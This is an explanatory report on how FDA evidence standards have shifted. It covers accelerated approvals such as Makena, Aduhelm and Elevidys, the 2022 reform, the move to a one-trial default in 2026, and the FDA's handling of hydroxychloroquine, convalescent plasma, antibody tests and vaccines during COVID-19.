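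Makena is a hormone injection for pregnant women who have previously given birth early. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on a trial of 463 women, in which 37% of those on the drug delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The trial used early delivery as a surrogate for the outcome that mattered, the baby's health. In 2019 the confirmatory trial, with about 1,700 women, found no benefit. Among women on the drug, 11.0% delivered before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo, and their babies were no healthier. Makena's owner objected that most of the women lived in Russia and Ukraine and were at lower risk than American patients. But the American women in the trial showed no clear benefit either.

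The FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 in October 2019 to recommend withdrawing Makena. A year later the agency's drug center proposed withdrawing it, but the company refused and asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The FDA withdrew Makena in April 2023, four years after the first report that the trial had failed.

Biogen's antibody Aduhelm clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped its two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. After analyzing more data, the company said that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than patients on placebo. The other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain.

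At that meeting, FDA staff said they were not using amyloid as a surrogate for effectiveness. But in June 2021 the agency gave Aduhelm accelerated approval using the drug's reduction of amyloid plaque as a surrogate, so the advisers never voted on the rationale for approval. The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial, and the company set a price of $56,000 a year.

Medicare, the federal health insurer for people aged 65 and over, would have paid for most patients' treatment. In April 2022 it decided to cover Aduhelm, and any similar antibody whose approval was based on a surrogate, only for patients in randomized trials. Patient groups protested that this cut off access to a drug the FDA had approved. By limiting payment, Medicare also restored much of the pressure for evidence that the FDA had given up when it approved the drug. Few patients got Aduhelm. In January 2024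 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, which had about 1,000 participants, so the trial never established whether the drug helped patients.

Amyloid may have some value as a surrogate. The FDA gave accelerated approval to a similar antibody, Leqembi, in January 2023 and converted this to full approval six months later, after a large trial found that the drug slowed decline by 27%, a modest effect. Published analyses disagree about how well changes in amyloid predict changes in memory and thinking. If amyloid does have some value as a surrogate, Aduhelm may have helped some patients a little, and the abandoned trial might have shown this.

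Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in which boys lack dystrophin, a protein that protects their muscles. One infusion carries a gene for a shortened version of the protein into muscle cells. In June 2023 the FDA granted accelerated approval to the drug, made by Sarepta, for boys aged four and five who could still walk. The surrogate was the amount of shortened protein in treated boys' muscles. The confirmatory trial was already running and reported four months later. Over a year, treated boys gained 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys on placebo gained 1.9, a difference that could have been due to chance. Some secondary measures, such as the time it took to stand up from the floor, favored the drug.

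In June 2024 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA center responsible for gene therapies, overruled its reviewers and converted the accelerated approval to full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, based on those secondary measures. He also granted accelerated approval for patients who could no longer walk. The main evidence for that group was the surrogate, the level of the protein, although raising it had just failed to produce a clear gain on the main measure in patients who could walk.

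In March and June 2025 Sarepta disclosed that two teenagers who could not walk had died of liver failure after the infusion. A third patient died in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy for a different muscle disease. On July 18 the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused, then agreed three days later. A week after that, the FDA allowed it to resume shipments for patients who could walk. In November the agency removed the approval for patients who could not walk and added its most serious warning to the label.

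### The 2022 reform

In 1994, the Treatment Action Group said it would support accelerated approval of a protease inhibitor only if trials measuring clinical outcomes were "well underway" (Harrington, 1995, *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for Invirase Brand Saquinavir*). Congress took up the idea after the dispute over Aduhelm. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or start within a set time afterwards. The agency must also specify the conditions of the trial, which can include enrollment targets and a completion date.

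RAPS's *FDA and industry support fixes to accelerated approval* quotes Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay, a senior official in the FDA's drug center, as saying that under the old rules, when a drug met the other criteria but the trial was missing, "we couldn't say no". The act also replaced the slow hearing process that had kept Makena on sale. A company that wants to fight a withdrawal now gets notice, a public comment period, a written appeal, a meeting with the head of the FDA or a deputy and, if it asks, the opinion of an advisory committee.

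The law says only that the FDA "may" require a trial to be under way, as lawyers stressed in Pink Sheet's *A Greater Power*. But Richard Pazdur, the head of the agency's cancer division, said that he would not grant accelerated approval without a trial under way, even to a drug that looked safe and effective. The FDA also began rejecting applications whose confirmatory trials were not far enough along, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*.

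Of the 11 new products that received accelerated approval in 2023, only one, a vaccine for a tropical disease, had no trial under way. In the older group that Tibau and colleagues studied, 21 of 102 had none. The comparison is rough because 11 is a small number and the older group included only cancer drugs that eventually converted to regular approval. It is also too early to tell whether the law gets more trials finished, since the median conversion took about three years before the reform.

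The one clear test of the new withdrawal procedure has been Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. It received accelerated approval in February 2021, and the FDA withdrew the approval in February 2024 after a trial raised concerns that patients taking it died sooner. Pazdur still called the process "arduous".

The reform's main limit is that starting a confirmatory trial earlier does not help if the trial measures the wrong thing or the FDA discounts the result. The confirmatory trial for Elevidys was under way at approval and reported promptly, as the new law intends, but the FDA converted the accelerated approval to a regular one even though the trial missed its main goal. Parikh and his colleagues found that sponsors were more likely to finish trials on time when the FDA accepted weaker endpoints, so pushing for punctual trials could reward less informative ones. A company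 can also avoid the confirmatory trial if the FDA grants regular approval on a surrogate endpoint.

### The case for accelerated approval

Defenders of accelerated approval can point to drugs that later received full approval. Keytruda, which helps the immune system attack tumors, received accelerated approval for a form of lung cancer in 2015 and full approval the following year. Retevmo, for thyroid cancers with a particular genetic change, went from accelerated to full approval between 2020 and 2024. Parikh, who has criticized the FDA's inconsistent demands on sponsors, says that most of the accelerated approvals he has seen as an oncologist have been confirmed and that early access improved many of his patients' lives.

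FDA staff have called failed drugs "an expected trade-off" of getting other drugs to patients early. Karas, in *Redressing the Harm of Accelerated Approval*, accepts that there is a trade-off but objects that failed drugs leave patients worse off. Some have suffered severe side effects, and many have paid heavily for the drug. Karas would keep the pathway and compensate those patients from a fund, with companies whose drugs are withdrawn paying part of the cost. The fund would also give companies a reason to be careful about which drugs they put forward.

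A withdrawn drug can also prove useful later. Blenrep, another myeloma treatment, lost its accelerated approval in February 2023 after a trial found it no better than existing drugs. The FDA approved it again in late 2025 as part of a combination that had worked better than standard treatment.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated how much longer Medicare patients lived because of early access. About 179,000 of these patients received cancer drugs between accelerated approval and the final decision, for 90 uses approved from 2012 to 2020. Using survival results from the trials, they estimated a total gain of about 76,000 years of life, an average of five months per patient. Medicare covers only part of the population, so the full gain was larger.

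Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the gains. Almost half of the patients took drugs for uses in which trials found no survival benefit, and the lymphoma drugs may have caused a net loss of years of life. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. The figure was $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

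Nobody knew in advance which three approvals would matter, which is a good argument for approving many drugs early on surrogates. It does not justify leaving the unconfirmed ones on sale for years. Breast cancer drugs that extended survival spent an average of 16 months in the early-access period, compared with 36 months for those that did not. In their analysis, when Naci and colleagues capped early access at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost of each year of life gained fell by about a third.

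## How has the evidence behind ordinary drug approvals changed?

Most new drugs receive regular rather than accelerated approval. For decades, the FDA expected two positive pivotal trials before granting regular approval. Afterward, the company usually doesn't have to show again that its drug works, so the evidence from before launch may be the best that patients ever get.

The Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 loosened this expectation by letting the FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled study plus "confirmatory evidence" as proof of effectiveness. According to Prasad and Makary, confirmatory evidence can be laboratory research on how the drug acts, results in a related disease, animal studies, data on similar drugs, records from ordinary medical care or a second controlled trial. These kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength. A second trial may well contradict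 the first, but research on how the drug acts seldom will, because a company would not usually pay for a pivotal trial unless that research looked promising.

### How many trials support an approval

*Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) covers 273 new drugs that the FDA approved for 339 uses in 1995–1997, 2005–2007 and 2015–2017. Using the FDA's files, it counts the trials that the agency's reviewers had called pivotal or treated as essential. The share of uses with at least two such trials fell from 81% in the first period to 60% in the second and 53% in the third. The share with no comparison group in any of these trials rose from 4% in the first period to 17% in the third.

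Accelerated approval cannot explain all of this, because it accounted for only about 17% of the new drugs in the last period. Even if all of those drugs had a single trial and all accelerated approvals in the 1990s had two, that would explain only about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

Drugs can also enter three other special programs, Priority Review, Fast Track and Breakthrough Therapy, and still receive regular approval. Among drugs in any of the four programs, the share of uses with two trials fell from 75% to 38%. Among the rest it fell from 83% to 74%. That smaller drop could be due to chance, but this group had only 43 uses in the last period, too few to rule out a substantial decline. Some of the evidence for drugs outside the programs got stronger. The median number of patients in the pivotal trials for each use more than doubled, from 805 to 1,740, and the share of uses with a trial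 of at least six months rose from 17% to 40%.

The programs also grew from 35% of new drugs to 64%. If only that share had changed, about 78% of uses would still have had two trials. Most of the decline therefore happened because the FDA accepted fewer trials for drugs inside the programs.

Some of the decline in evidence may be justified. Cancer rose from 11% to 27% of new uses, and rare diseases from 13% to 38%, and both can be good grounds for accepting less evidence. It is not possible to tell from the counts whether the decline is due to these reasons or to a habit of asking for less.

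Robert Kaplan's research group at Stanford has followed approvals since then. In *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017*, Kaplan, Koong and Irvin (2023) found that 19 of that year's 46 approvals were each based on a single trial. Narayan and colleagues, including all three, covered 2016 to 2024 and found that the most common number of studies per approval had been one since 2017.

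| Years of approval | Share resting on one trial | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995–1997 | 19% | Zhang and colleagues |
| 2005–2007 | 40% | Zhang and colleagues |
| 2015–2017 | 47% | Zhang and colleagues |
| 2017 | 41% | Kaplan and colleagues |
| 2021 | 77% | Narayan and colleagues |
| 2024 | 69% | Narayan and colleagues |

The two groups counted differently, so the table is a better guide to the direction of change than to its rate. Narayan and colleagues included some closely related studies as well as the trials the FDA relied on, and report that 59% of the 2016 approvals had three or more trials, compared with 6% of the 2024 approvals. The 2016 figure is hard to reconcile with the count by Zhang and colleagues, in which the typical use approved in 2015–2017 had one pivotal trial. The drop since 2016 is probably real but less steep than it looks.

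Their yearly averages, which fall from 3.4 trials per approval to 1.4, are less reliable. They attribute a jump to 2.49 in 2023 to one diabetes drug with nine trials, and report an average of 1.85 without it. One drug could raise a simple average that much only if the FDA had approved about 11 drugs that year, and it usually approves several times as many, so the averages probably give extra weight to drugs with many registered studies.

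Narayan and colleagues also found that industry's share of the studies registered for each year's new drugs rose from 45% to 80%. Part of that rise may come from timing. Universities and hospitals often study a drug after its launch, and they had up to seven years to do so for the 2016 drugs but only months for the 2024 ones.

These counts cannot show whether more useless or harmful drugs reached patients. Narayan and colleagues are tracking safety warnings and withdrawals, but they say too little time has passed to tell. They found that companies still relied mostly on late-stage trials, so the FDA was accepting fewer late-stage trials without replacing them with small early ones.

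### Regular approvals on surrogate endpoints

The strength of the evidence depends on what trials measure as well as how many there are. A 2026 study in JAMA found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals for additional uses, based on surrogate endpoints, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. For these approvals, the FDA accepted the kind of measurement that accelerated approval was designed for, but did not require a confirmatory trial.

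These approvals were not necessarily mistakes. Some surrogates predict longer survival well, and when the FDA considers an additional use for a drug, it already has evidence from the first. The study also covers only cancer, where surrogates are unusually common. Among new drugs of all kinds, Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in the share of uses whose pivotal trials measured only surrogates (40% in the 1990s and 45% in 2015–2017). Reliance on surrogates in regular approvals may therefore be an old practice rather than a sign that standards have recently declined.

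### One trial by default

Most new drugs were already reaching the market on one pivotal trial when Prasad and Makary made that the default in February 2026. They argue that the announcement still matters because people and institutions tend to stick with a default, and because companies were unsure when the FDA would accept one trial.

The main reason given for requiring one trial instead of two is that drug developers now understand how their products act. But the heart drugs in the CAST trial suppressed extra heartbeats as intended, and more patients died on them than on placebo. Biogen ran two large trials of Aduhelm, and only one was favorable. If it had run only that one, the FDA would not have seen the unfavorable result. The FDA approved the drug anyway, so a second trial protects patients only if officials act on its result.

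Prasad and Makary also argue that the quality of trials matters more than the number. Two trials can mislead if the comparison group gets an outdated treatment or if the company chooses its analysis after seeing the data. This is fair, but the FDA could already insist on better trials when it wanted two.

Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, told Al-Faruque that many of the heart trials he had worked on were each large enough to meet the statistical standard of two trials. A single trial can guard against a fluke as well as two can if it has to pass a stricter threshold, but Prasad and Makary set no such threshold. A second trial might also expose a hidden bias in the first one's design, which the first trial cannot do by itself, even if it is very large.

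Their third reason is cost. They say a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years. They suggest that cheaper development would weaken the industry's usual justification for high prices. An industry expert, speaking anonymously, doubted that the policy would lower prices.

The FDA may still ask for two trials if a drug's mechanism is vague, or if the trial measures a short-term or surrogate outcome or has some flaw. Read literally, the surrogate exception would cover a large share of cancer drugs. But Prasad and Makary note that single trials already support most cancer approvals, so it is unclear how often the FDA would use the exception. The industry expert similarly complained that companies wanted to know when they would need two trials and could not learn this from the article.

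Former officials objected mostly to how the FDA made the decision. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked whether Prasad and Makary had consulted the agency's own drug center, companies, patients or foreign regulators. Pitts noted that the FDA normally publishes draft guidance with such a change, and called it dangerous for a two-page editorial to transform drug review. Califf found the factors Prasad and Makary listed reasonable but thought the article too short for a policy. Richard Pazdur, the cancer regulator who had insisted on early confirmatory trials, left the agency in 2025 soon after taking over its drug center. Pazdur told The Wall Street Journal that the move to one trial, and how the agency announced it, contributed to the decision to leave.

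The policy only partly meets the four tests for justified loosening. Two named officials announced it in a leading journal, which is far more open than a gradual change in practice. But the practice had already changed, and the officials ratified it without first consulting the public.

The claim of new knowledge is plausible but unsupported. The FDA could test it by counting in its own files how often a drug's second pivotal trial failed after the first succeeded, but Prasad and Makary don't give this figure. If such failures were rare, the second trial would seldom be worth its cost.

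The policy's weakest point is collecting the missing evidence later. A company whose drug gets accelerated approval must run a confirmatory trial, but a company whose drug gets regular approval based on one trial normally doesn't have to. Prasad and Makary mention an initiative to collect data on all drugs and devices after launch, but Califf noted that they gave no details. If the data come from medical records and insurance claims, they will be a weak substitute for a randomized trial.

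A later commissioner could restore the two-trial default without going to Congress. Withdrawing individual approvals would be harder, because the quicker withdrawal procedure Congress created in 2022 applies only to accelerated approvals.

### Approval on a plausible mechanism

Five days after the article appeared, HHS, the department that includes the FDA, announced draft guidance for treatments made for very few patients. It covers mainly gene editing and drugs that act on RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions. Some of the diseases these treatments target are so rare that there aren't enough patients for a randomized trial.

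Under the draft, a company must identify the abnormality that causes the disease, show that the treatment targets it or something close to it, and confirm that the treatment hit its target in patients. The company also needs good data on how the disease progresses without treatment, to use in place of a control group. For regular approval, patients must show improvement in a clinical outcome, the course of their disease or an established biomarker. The trial can be very small, but the results must be strong enough to rule out chance.

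The guidance also covers diseases in which mutations in the same gene vary from patient to patient. A company could test its gene editor on some of the mutations, win approval, and then add versions for mutations that no trial had included, relying on the shared mechanism.

The case for this approach is much stronger than the case for one trial by default. If untreated children with a disease always decline and treated children recover, results from a few patients can be convincing. The same reasoning fails when the disease varies a lot from person to person. A shared mechanism is also weak evidence of safety, since each new version of a gene editor could cut DNA in a different wrong place. The draft leaves room to extend the approach to other tailored treatments, so much will depend on how strictly the FDA applies the condition that a randomized trial is not feasible.

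### Reversals after Makary left

While its leaders were lowering the default evidence requirement, the FDA also turned away several treatments with weak trial designs. Makary resigned in May 2026 after public clashes with lawmakers, drug companies and President Trump, and Prasad also left. The agency then changed course on at least three products, according to Axios' *The FDA's industry-friendly about-face*.

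The first was Replimune's melanoma treatment, a modified herpes virus that doctors inject into tumors. The FDA had rejected it twice. The evidence came from a trial with no comparison group, in which every patient also received the immunotherapy Opdivo. Before an advisory meeting in July, FDA staff suggested that the company's analysis had inflated the response rate (Carey, *Replimune's rollercoaster*). The advisers still voted 10 to 3 that the results were interpretable and clinically meaningful.

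On August 6 the FDA granted the drug, now called Tudriqev, accelerated approval. About a quarter of patients had responded, and their responses lasted a median of nearly 14 months (FDA, 2026). A trial comparing the combination with standard drugs is under way, with results expected in late 2027 (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*). Outside advice supported this reversal and a confirmatory trial was under way, which has not always been the case when the FDA overrode its reviewers.

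The second product is uniQure's AMT-130, a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. Surgeons deliver it into the brain in a single operation. The company wanted approval based on three years of data from early-stage studies, comparing treated patients with similar untreated patients from a registry. This comparison can mislead because people who volunteer for brain surgery may differ from registry patients in ways that matching does not capture. In one of the studies, uniQure randomly assigned 26 patients to the therapy or a sham operation. But only ten had the sham operation, and four of them received the therapy about a year later, according to uniQure (2026).

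The FDA had resisted this plan but accepted it in June (Bell, 2026, *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*). The evidence then weakened in late September, when the four-year results missed their main goal (Nexithon Technologies, 2026, *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint*). In November the FDA accepted the application for review, with a decision due by May 1, 2027. It tentatively plans to consult outside advisers. The confirmatory trial, planned for about 200 patients, had not yet enrolled anyone.

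The third is Regenxbio's gene therapy for Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease. The FDA rejected it early in 2026, and in June the company confirmed that the agency was reconsidering.

Tim Hunt, who heads the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, told Axios that the FDA was discarding its earlier leaders' "unhealthy fixation on methodological purity". His complaint doesn't conflict much with the one-trial policy, because Prasad and Makary were willing to accept one trial but wanted it to be well controlled. Tudriqev's trial had no comparison group, and the main evidence for AMT-130 was a comparison with untreated patients from a registry.

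An FDA spokesperson said that the agency's scientific standards "have not changed". The law has not changed, but if similar evidence can fail under one set of officials and succeed under the next, the outcome depends on how officials apply the law. The earlier officials may have been too strict, as the advisers' vote on Tudriqev suggests, or their successors may be too lenient. Peter Kolchinsky, a biotech investor who welcomed the changes, complained of a year and a half of "decision-making by personality" and wanted to see six steady months before judging the new leaders.

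On October 14 the FDA announced that it would "reimagine" how it regulates treatments for rare diseases, to make reviews more flexible. One analyst thought this would leave investors with less of a "guessing game" (Jensen, 2026, *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*). Published criteria would at least let outsiders see what the agency had decided to accept, which they could not do while it was reversing itself product by product.

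The people who will apply the plan keep changing. Kyle Diamantas, who became acting commissioner after Makary, resigned effective December 4. His replacement is Sara Brenner, a physician and the agency's principal deputy commissioner until April, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). Trump had nominated Heidi Overton, a White House adviser, for the permanent job, but the White House withdrew her nomination in November as Republican support in the Senate wavered.

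## What happened to evidence standards in the COVID-19 emergency?

The FDA can ordinarily approve a drug only on substantial evidence that it works. In an emergency, it can let people use an unapproved product on much less evidence by issuing an emergency use authorization (EUA), a power it has had since 2004. The health secretary must first declare that an emergency justifies using EUAs, as Alex Azar did for COVID-19 tests on February 4, 2020.

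The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) lists four conditions for an emergency use authorization (EUA). The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. It must also be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" against the disease, and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. Normally, the maker of a medical device must provide "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. An EUA ends when the emergency declaration ends, or sooner if the FDA revokes it.

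The "may be effective" standard is only a minimum, and the FDA can ask for more. In 2020 it asked for very different amounts of evidence for two treatments, a class of blood tests, and the first vaccines.

### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine and its close relative chloroquine are old malaria drugs. On March 19, 2020, President Trump said that hydroxychloroquine "could be a game changer". Two days later he cited a French study of 36 patients and called for doctors to start using the drug immediately. Many scientists criticized the study for its size and methods. On March 28 the FDA authorized both drugs for some hospitalized COVID-19 patients.

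The authorization changed less than it seemed to, because the FDA had already approved hydroxychloroquine for other diseases and doctors could prescribe it for any purpose. According to FactCheck.org's *Azar, Trump Mislead on FDA’s Hydroxychloroquine Decision*, the government needed the authorization to legally hand out drugs from the national stockpile, including donated chloroquine tablets that the FDA had never approved. Hydroxychloroquine prescriptions rose by nearly 2,000% in March, although the authorization covered only the last four days of that month.

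On April 24 the FDA warned that hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine could cause dangerous heart rhythms. On June 5 a large British trial called RECOVERY reported that hydroxychloroquine did not save lives, and on June 15 the FDA revoked the drugs' emergency authorization. The FDA acted within ten days of the trial result, whereas Makena, a drug for preventing early births, stayed on the market for four years after its confirmatory trial failed. Emergency authorization made it easier for the FDA to allow a drug on weak evidence, but it also made the drug much easier to remove.

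The White House kept pressing for the drug after the FDA revoked the authorization. Most of what is known about this comes from emails and interviews that the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published in August 2022. The subcommittee's Democratic majority was building a case against Trump's officials, but the emails and the interview with Stephen Hahn, who led the FDA in 2020, are first-hand evidence. Peter Navarro, a trade adviser with no medical training, repeatedly urged Hahn to reauthorize the drug, and Hahn told the subcommittee that this pressure was inappropriate. Steven Hatfill, who worked with Navarro as a volunteer, drafted a new request and arranged for the Henry Ford Health System in Detroit to submit it. Hatfill told a doctor there, "NEVER mention the White House together with my name". The FDA rejected the request in August 2020.

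Supporters of the drug argued that it had failed only in people who were already very ill. This was a fair objection, since an antiviral drug might work better early on. In June, the University of Minnesota reported results from a trial of 821 volunteers who took either the drug or a placebo within four days of exposure to the virus. Nearly 12% of those on the drug fell ill, compared with 14.3% on placebo, a difference that could have been due to chance. A Spanish trial with more than 2,300 people also found no significant benefit.

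### RECOVERY

The RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient on March 19, which, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, was only nine days after the investigators submitted their protocol. The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine nine days later. By June 8, the trial had enrolled 11,303 patients at 176 hospitals.

The investigators got this speed by asking very little of hospital staff. Anyone in hospital with suspected or proven COVID-19 could join if their doctor thought the treatments suitable. Staff entered the patient on a website, which assigned a treatment at random. They filled in one main follow-up form when the patient left hospital, died or reached 28 days, and the investigators took other information from routine health records. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces the approach to a trial of heart attack treatments in the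 1980s, whose organizers had also minimized the work of enrolling patients.

The trial first compared four drugs with usual care. One usual-care group could serve as the comparison for several drugs, so each new drug needed fewer extra patients. The investigators could drop a drug that was not working and add another without starting again. Patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. That would have been a serious weakness if the trial had measured how patients felt, but its main outcome was death within 28 days, which is hard to misjudge.

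| Treatment | Patients assigned to it | Patients on usual care | Died within 28 days, treated | Died within 28 days, usual care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hydroxychloroquine (early result) | 1,542 | 3,132 | 25.7% | 23.5% |
| Dexamethasone, all patients | 2,104 | 4,321 | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| Dexamethasone, patients on ventilators | 324 | 683 | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Convalescent plasma | 5,795 | 5,763 | 24.1% | 24.4% |

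Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that had been in use for decades, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The investigators announced the result on June 16, 89 days after the first patient enrolled.

The death rate was about two percentage points higher with hydroxychloroquine. That difference could have been due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out a meaningful reduction in deaths. Both results required a large trial, because a doctor who treats a few dozen patients can't tell a death rate of 23% from one of 26%.

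Britain's RECOVERY trial undermines the claim that an emergency leaves no time for randomized trials, although the country's national health service made it easier to run one trial nationwide. Doctors were already giving patients unproven drugs, and the trial added random assignment and a record of who died.

### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma, the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from a disease, contains antibodies that might help someone else fight it. Hahn told the subcommittee that the FDA had struggled to persuade American academics to run randomized trials of it. In April 2020 the agency instead set up a program with the Mayo Clinic that gave plasma to patients and recorded their outcomes. By late August more than 70,000 people had received it, but the program had no untreated group, so it could not show whether the plasma helped. Researchers answered that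 question in the randomized RECOVERY trial with fewer than 12,000 patients.

The FDA was preparing to authorize plasma in the second week of August when Francis Collins, the head of the National Institutes of Health, and other officials objected that the evidence was too weak. Collins told Hahn that Trump was dismayed by the delay. On August 22 Trump accused the "deep state" at the FDA of holding up vaccines and treatments until after the election. The FDA authorized plasma the next day, the day before the Republican National Convention.

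Peter Marks, the FDA official in charge of plasma and vaccines, had told Hahn that patients who got plasma rich in antibodies had a 35% improvement in survival after seven days, compared with similar patients who got plasma with fewer antibodies. This result covered only patients under 80 who were not on a breathing tube and were treated within three days of diagnosis. At a White House press conference, Hahn said that of 100 people sick with COVID-19, plasma would have saved 35. If ten of 100 such patients would otherwise have died, a 35% relative reduction would save three or four. Trump claimed that plasma had "proven to reduce mortality by 35 percent". Hahn apologized the next day, but Trump and Azar never corrected their statements.

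Abani, Abbas and colleagues (2021) reported in *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* that about 24% of patients died whether or not they received plasma. The plasma had to pass a stricter antibody test than the one the FDA used to define high-strength plasma. Patients had been ill for a median of nine days, so the trial was a weaker test of very early treatment. But there was no clear benefit even in patients who had not yet made their own antibodies, the group with the most to gain.

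Ten smaller randomized trials, with 1,495 patients in total, together suggested that convalescent plasma cut deaths by 23%, though this could have been due to chance. Adding the larger RECOVERY trial reduced the estimate to 2%. Regulators who accept a few small trials in an emergency risk being misled in this way.

It is hard to say how much White House pressure changed the outcome. Some FDA officials had favored authorization before Trump complained, doctors generally considered plasma safe, and "may be effective" is a low standard. The pressure may have affected mainly the date of the authorization and the exaggerated claims about plasma. But in the same month, the FDA resisted heavy pressure to reauthorize hydroxychloroquine, which a large randomized trial had shown didn't help. The agency had no comparable evidence on plasma.

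### Antibody tests

An antibody test looks for signs of a past infection and cannot reliably diagnose a current one. On March 16, 2020, the FDA said that companies could sell these tests without an emergency use authorization (EUA) if they checked the tests' accuracy themselves, notified the agency and stated that the FDA had not reviewed the tests. The FDA meant to limit their use to laboratories with special expertise. Its staff were busy with tests for the virus itself, and officials expected antibody tests to be used mostly for research on how far the virus had spread. In April, the FDA also relaxed some requirements for mental health apps.

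Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had told the FDA they planned to sell antibody tests, and 164 had done so by the end of April, according to Fierce Biotech. Demand had grown far beyond research. On March 31, a group of 113 members of Congress urged the government to deploy the tests quickly so that people could prove they were immune and go back to work, although scientists did not yet know whether antibodies gave lasting protection. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests, mistakenly believing they would help diagnose active infections. The manufacturer claimed that 97% of uninfected people would correctly test negative, but the true figure was close to 20%, according to *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021).

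Even a good antibody test can mislead when few people have had the disease. Suppose 5% of a city has been infected, and 1,000 residents take a test that detects 90% of past infections and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will correctly identify 45 of the 50 people who were infected and wrongly flag about 48 of the 950 who were not. More than half of the people who test positive will not have had the virus, and some of them may take fewer precautions because they believe they have.

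The FDA reversed its policy on May 4, when only 12 antibody tests had an emergency use authorization. It required manufacturers to apply for one within ten business days and set minimum accuracy levels of 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, FDA officials Shah and Shuren defended the original policy as right for mid-March and said that the balance of risks had since changed.

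The National Cancer Institute had also begun evaluating the antibody tests in its own laboratories, the first time the federal government had evaluated tests itself to help decide whether to authorize them. Two-thirds of the EUA requests for the tests it examined lacked adequate performance data. That share may overstate the problem across the market, because some tests went to the institute when the FDA needed more data about them.

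The FDA eventually removed 225 tests from its website and blocked imports from 88 companies. But West and colleagues point out that it did not recall the tests companies had already sold.

In February 2021 Jeffrey Shuren, who had helped write the defense of the policy, and Timothy Stenzel, who ran the FDA's office for diagnostic tests, called it "flawed" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They wrote that, with hindsight, they would have kept antibody tests off the market until the agency reviewed and authorized them, according to Oakes's *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (2021). They also blamed government officials for promoting the tests as a way to reopen the economy. Their account convincingly explains how a limited exception spread. The FDA based the policy on how laboratories would use the tests, but it did not control how politicians, employers and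 insurers would use them.

The FDA had made the opposite mistake with tests for the virus itself. In early February it authorized a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but many laboratories could not use it because of a faulty component. On February 24 public health laboratories asked the FDA to let them use their own tests without an EUA. The FDA refused until February 29, when it allowed qualified laboratories to start testing and apply afterward. Gibbs and Javitt, two lawyers who represent test makers, argue in *A Test of the Emergency (Use Authorization) System* that the refusal left the country without alternatives for several crucial weeks. They note that the FDA had left laboratories' own tests alone in the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

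Moving quickly had drawbacks here too. The FDA later examined 125 requests from laboratories for tests of this kind and found design or validation problems in 82. Gibbs and Javitt reply that some of these problems may have been incomplete paperwork rather than inaccurate tests. Even a mediocre test might have been better than none in February, when the virus was spreading undetected. Both mistakes show the need for independent checking. If the government had been able to evaluate tests in its own laboratories from the start, it could have let the good ones through quickly without relying on manufacturers' claims.

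### Vaccines

The FDA treated vaccines differently from the beginning. In June 2020, before any large American trial had started, it told companies that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases, with a margin of error that did not extend below 30%. Over the summer it told them to follow trial participants for a median of at least two months after their final dose before applying for an EUA, which meant that half the participants had to have been followed for at least that long. Hahn said that FDA staff chose two months by studying when side effects of earlier vaccines had appeared. The World Health Organization was proposing to ask for more safety data than the FDA did.

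In September, the FDA put the two-month rule into formal guidance and sent it to the White House for approval. By then, the rule would clearly delay any authorization until after the presidential election on November 3. Trump had said publicly that a vaccine might arrive before a "special date". Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, and other officials objected to the two-month wait, and on September 23 Trump called the guidance "a political move" that the White House might not approve. Hahn refused to change it, arguing that the press would report any change and that the public would then trust the vaccines less.

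In September 2020, nine vaccine companies publicly pledged to apply for authorization or approval only after a large final-stage trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The pledge made it harder for any one of them to apply early, and it left the White House without a company willing to do so.

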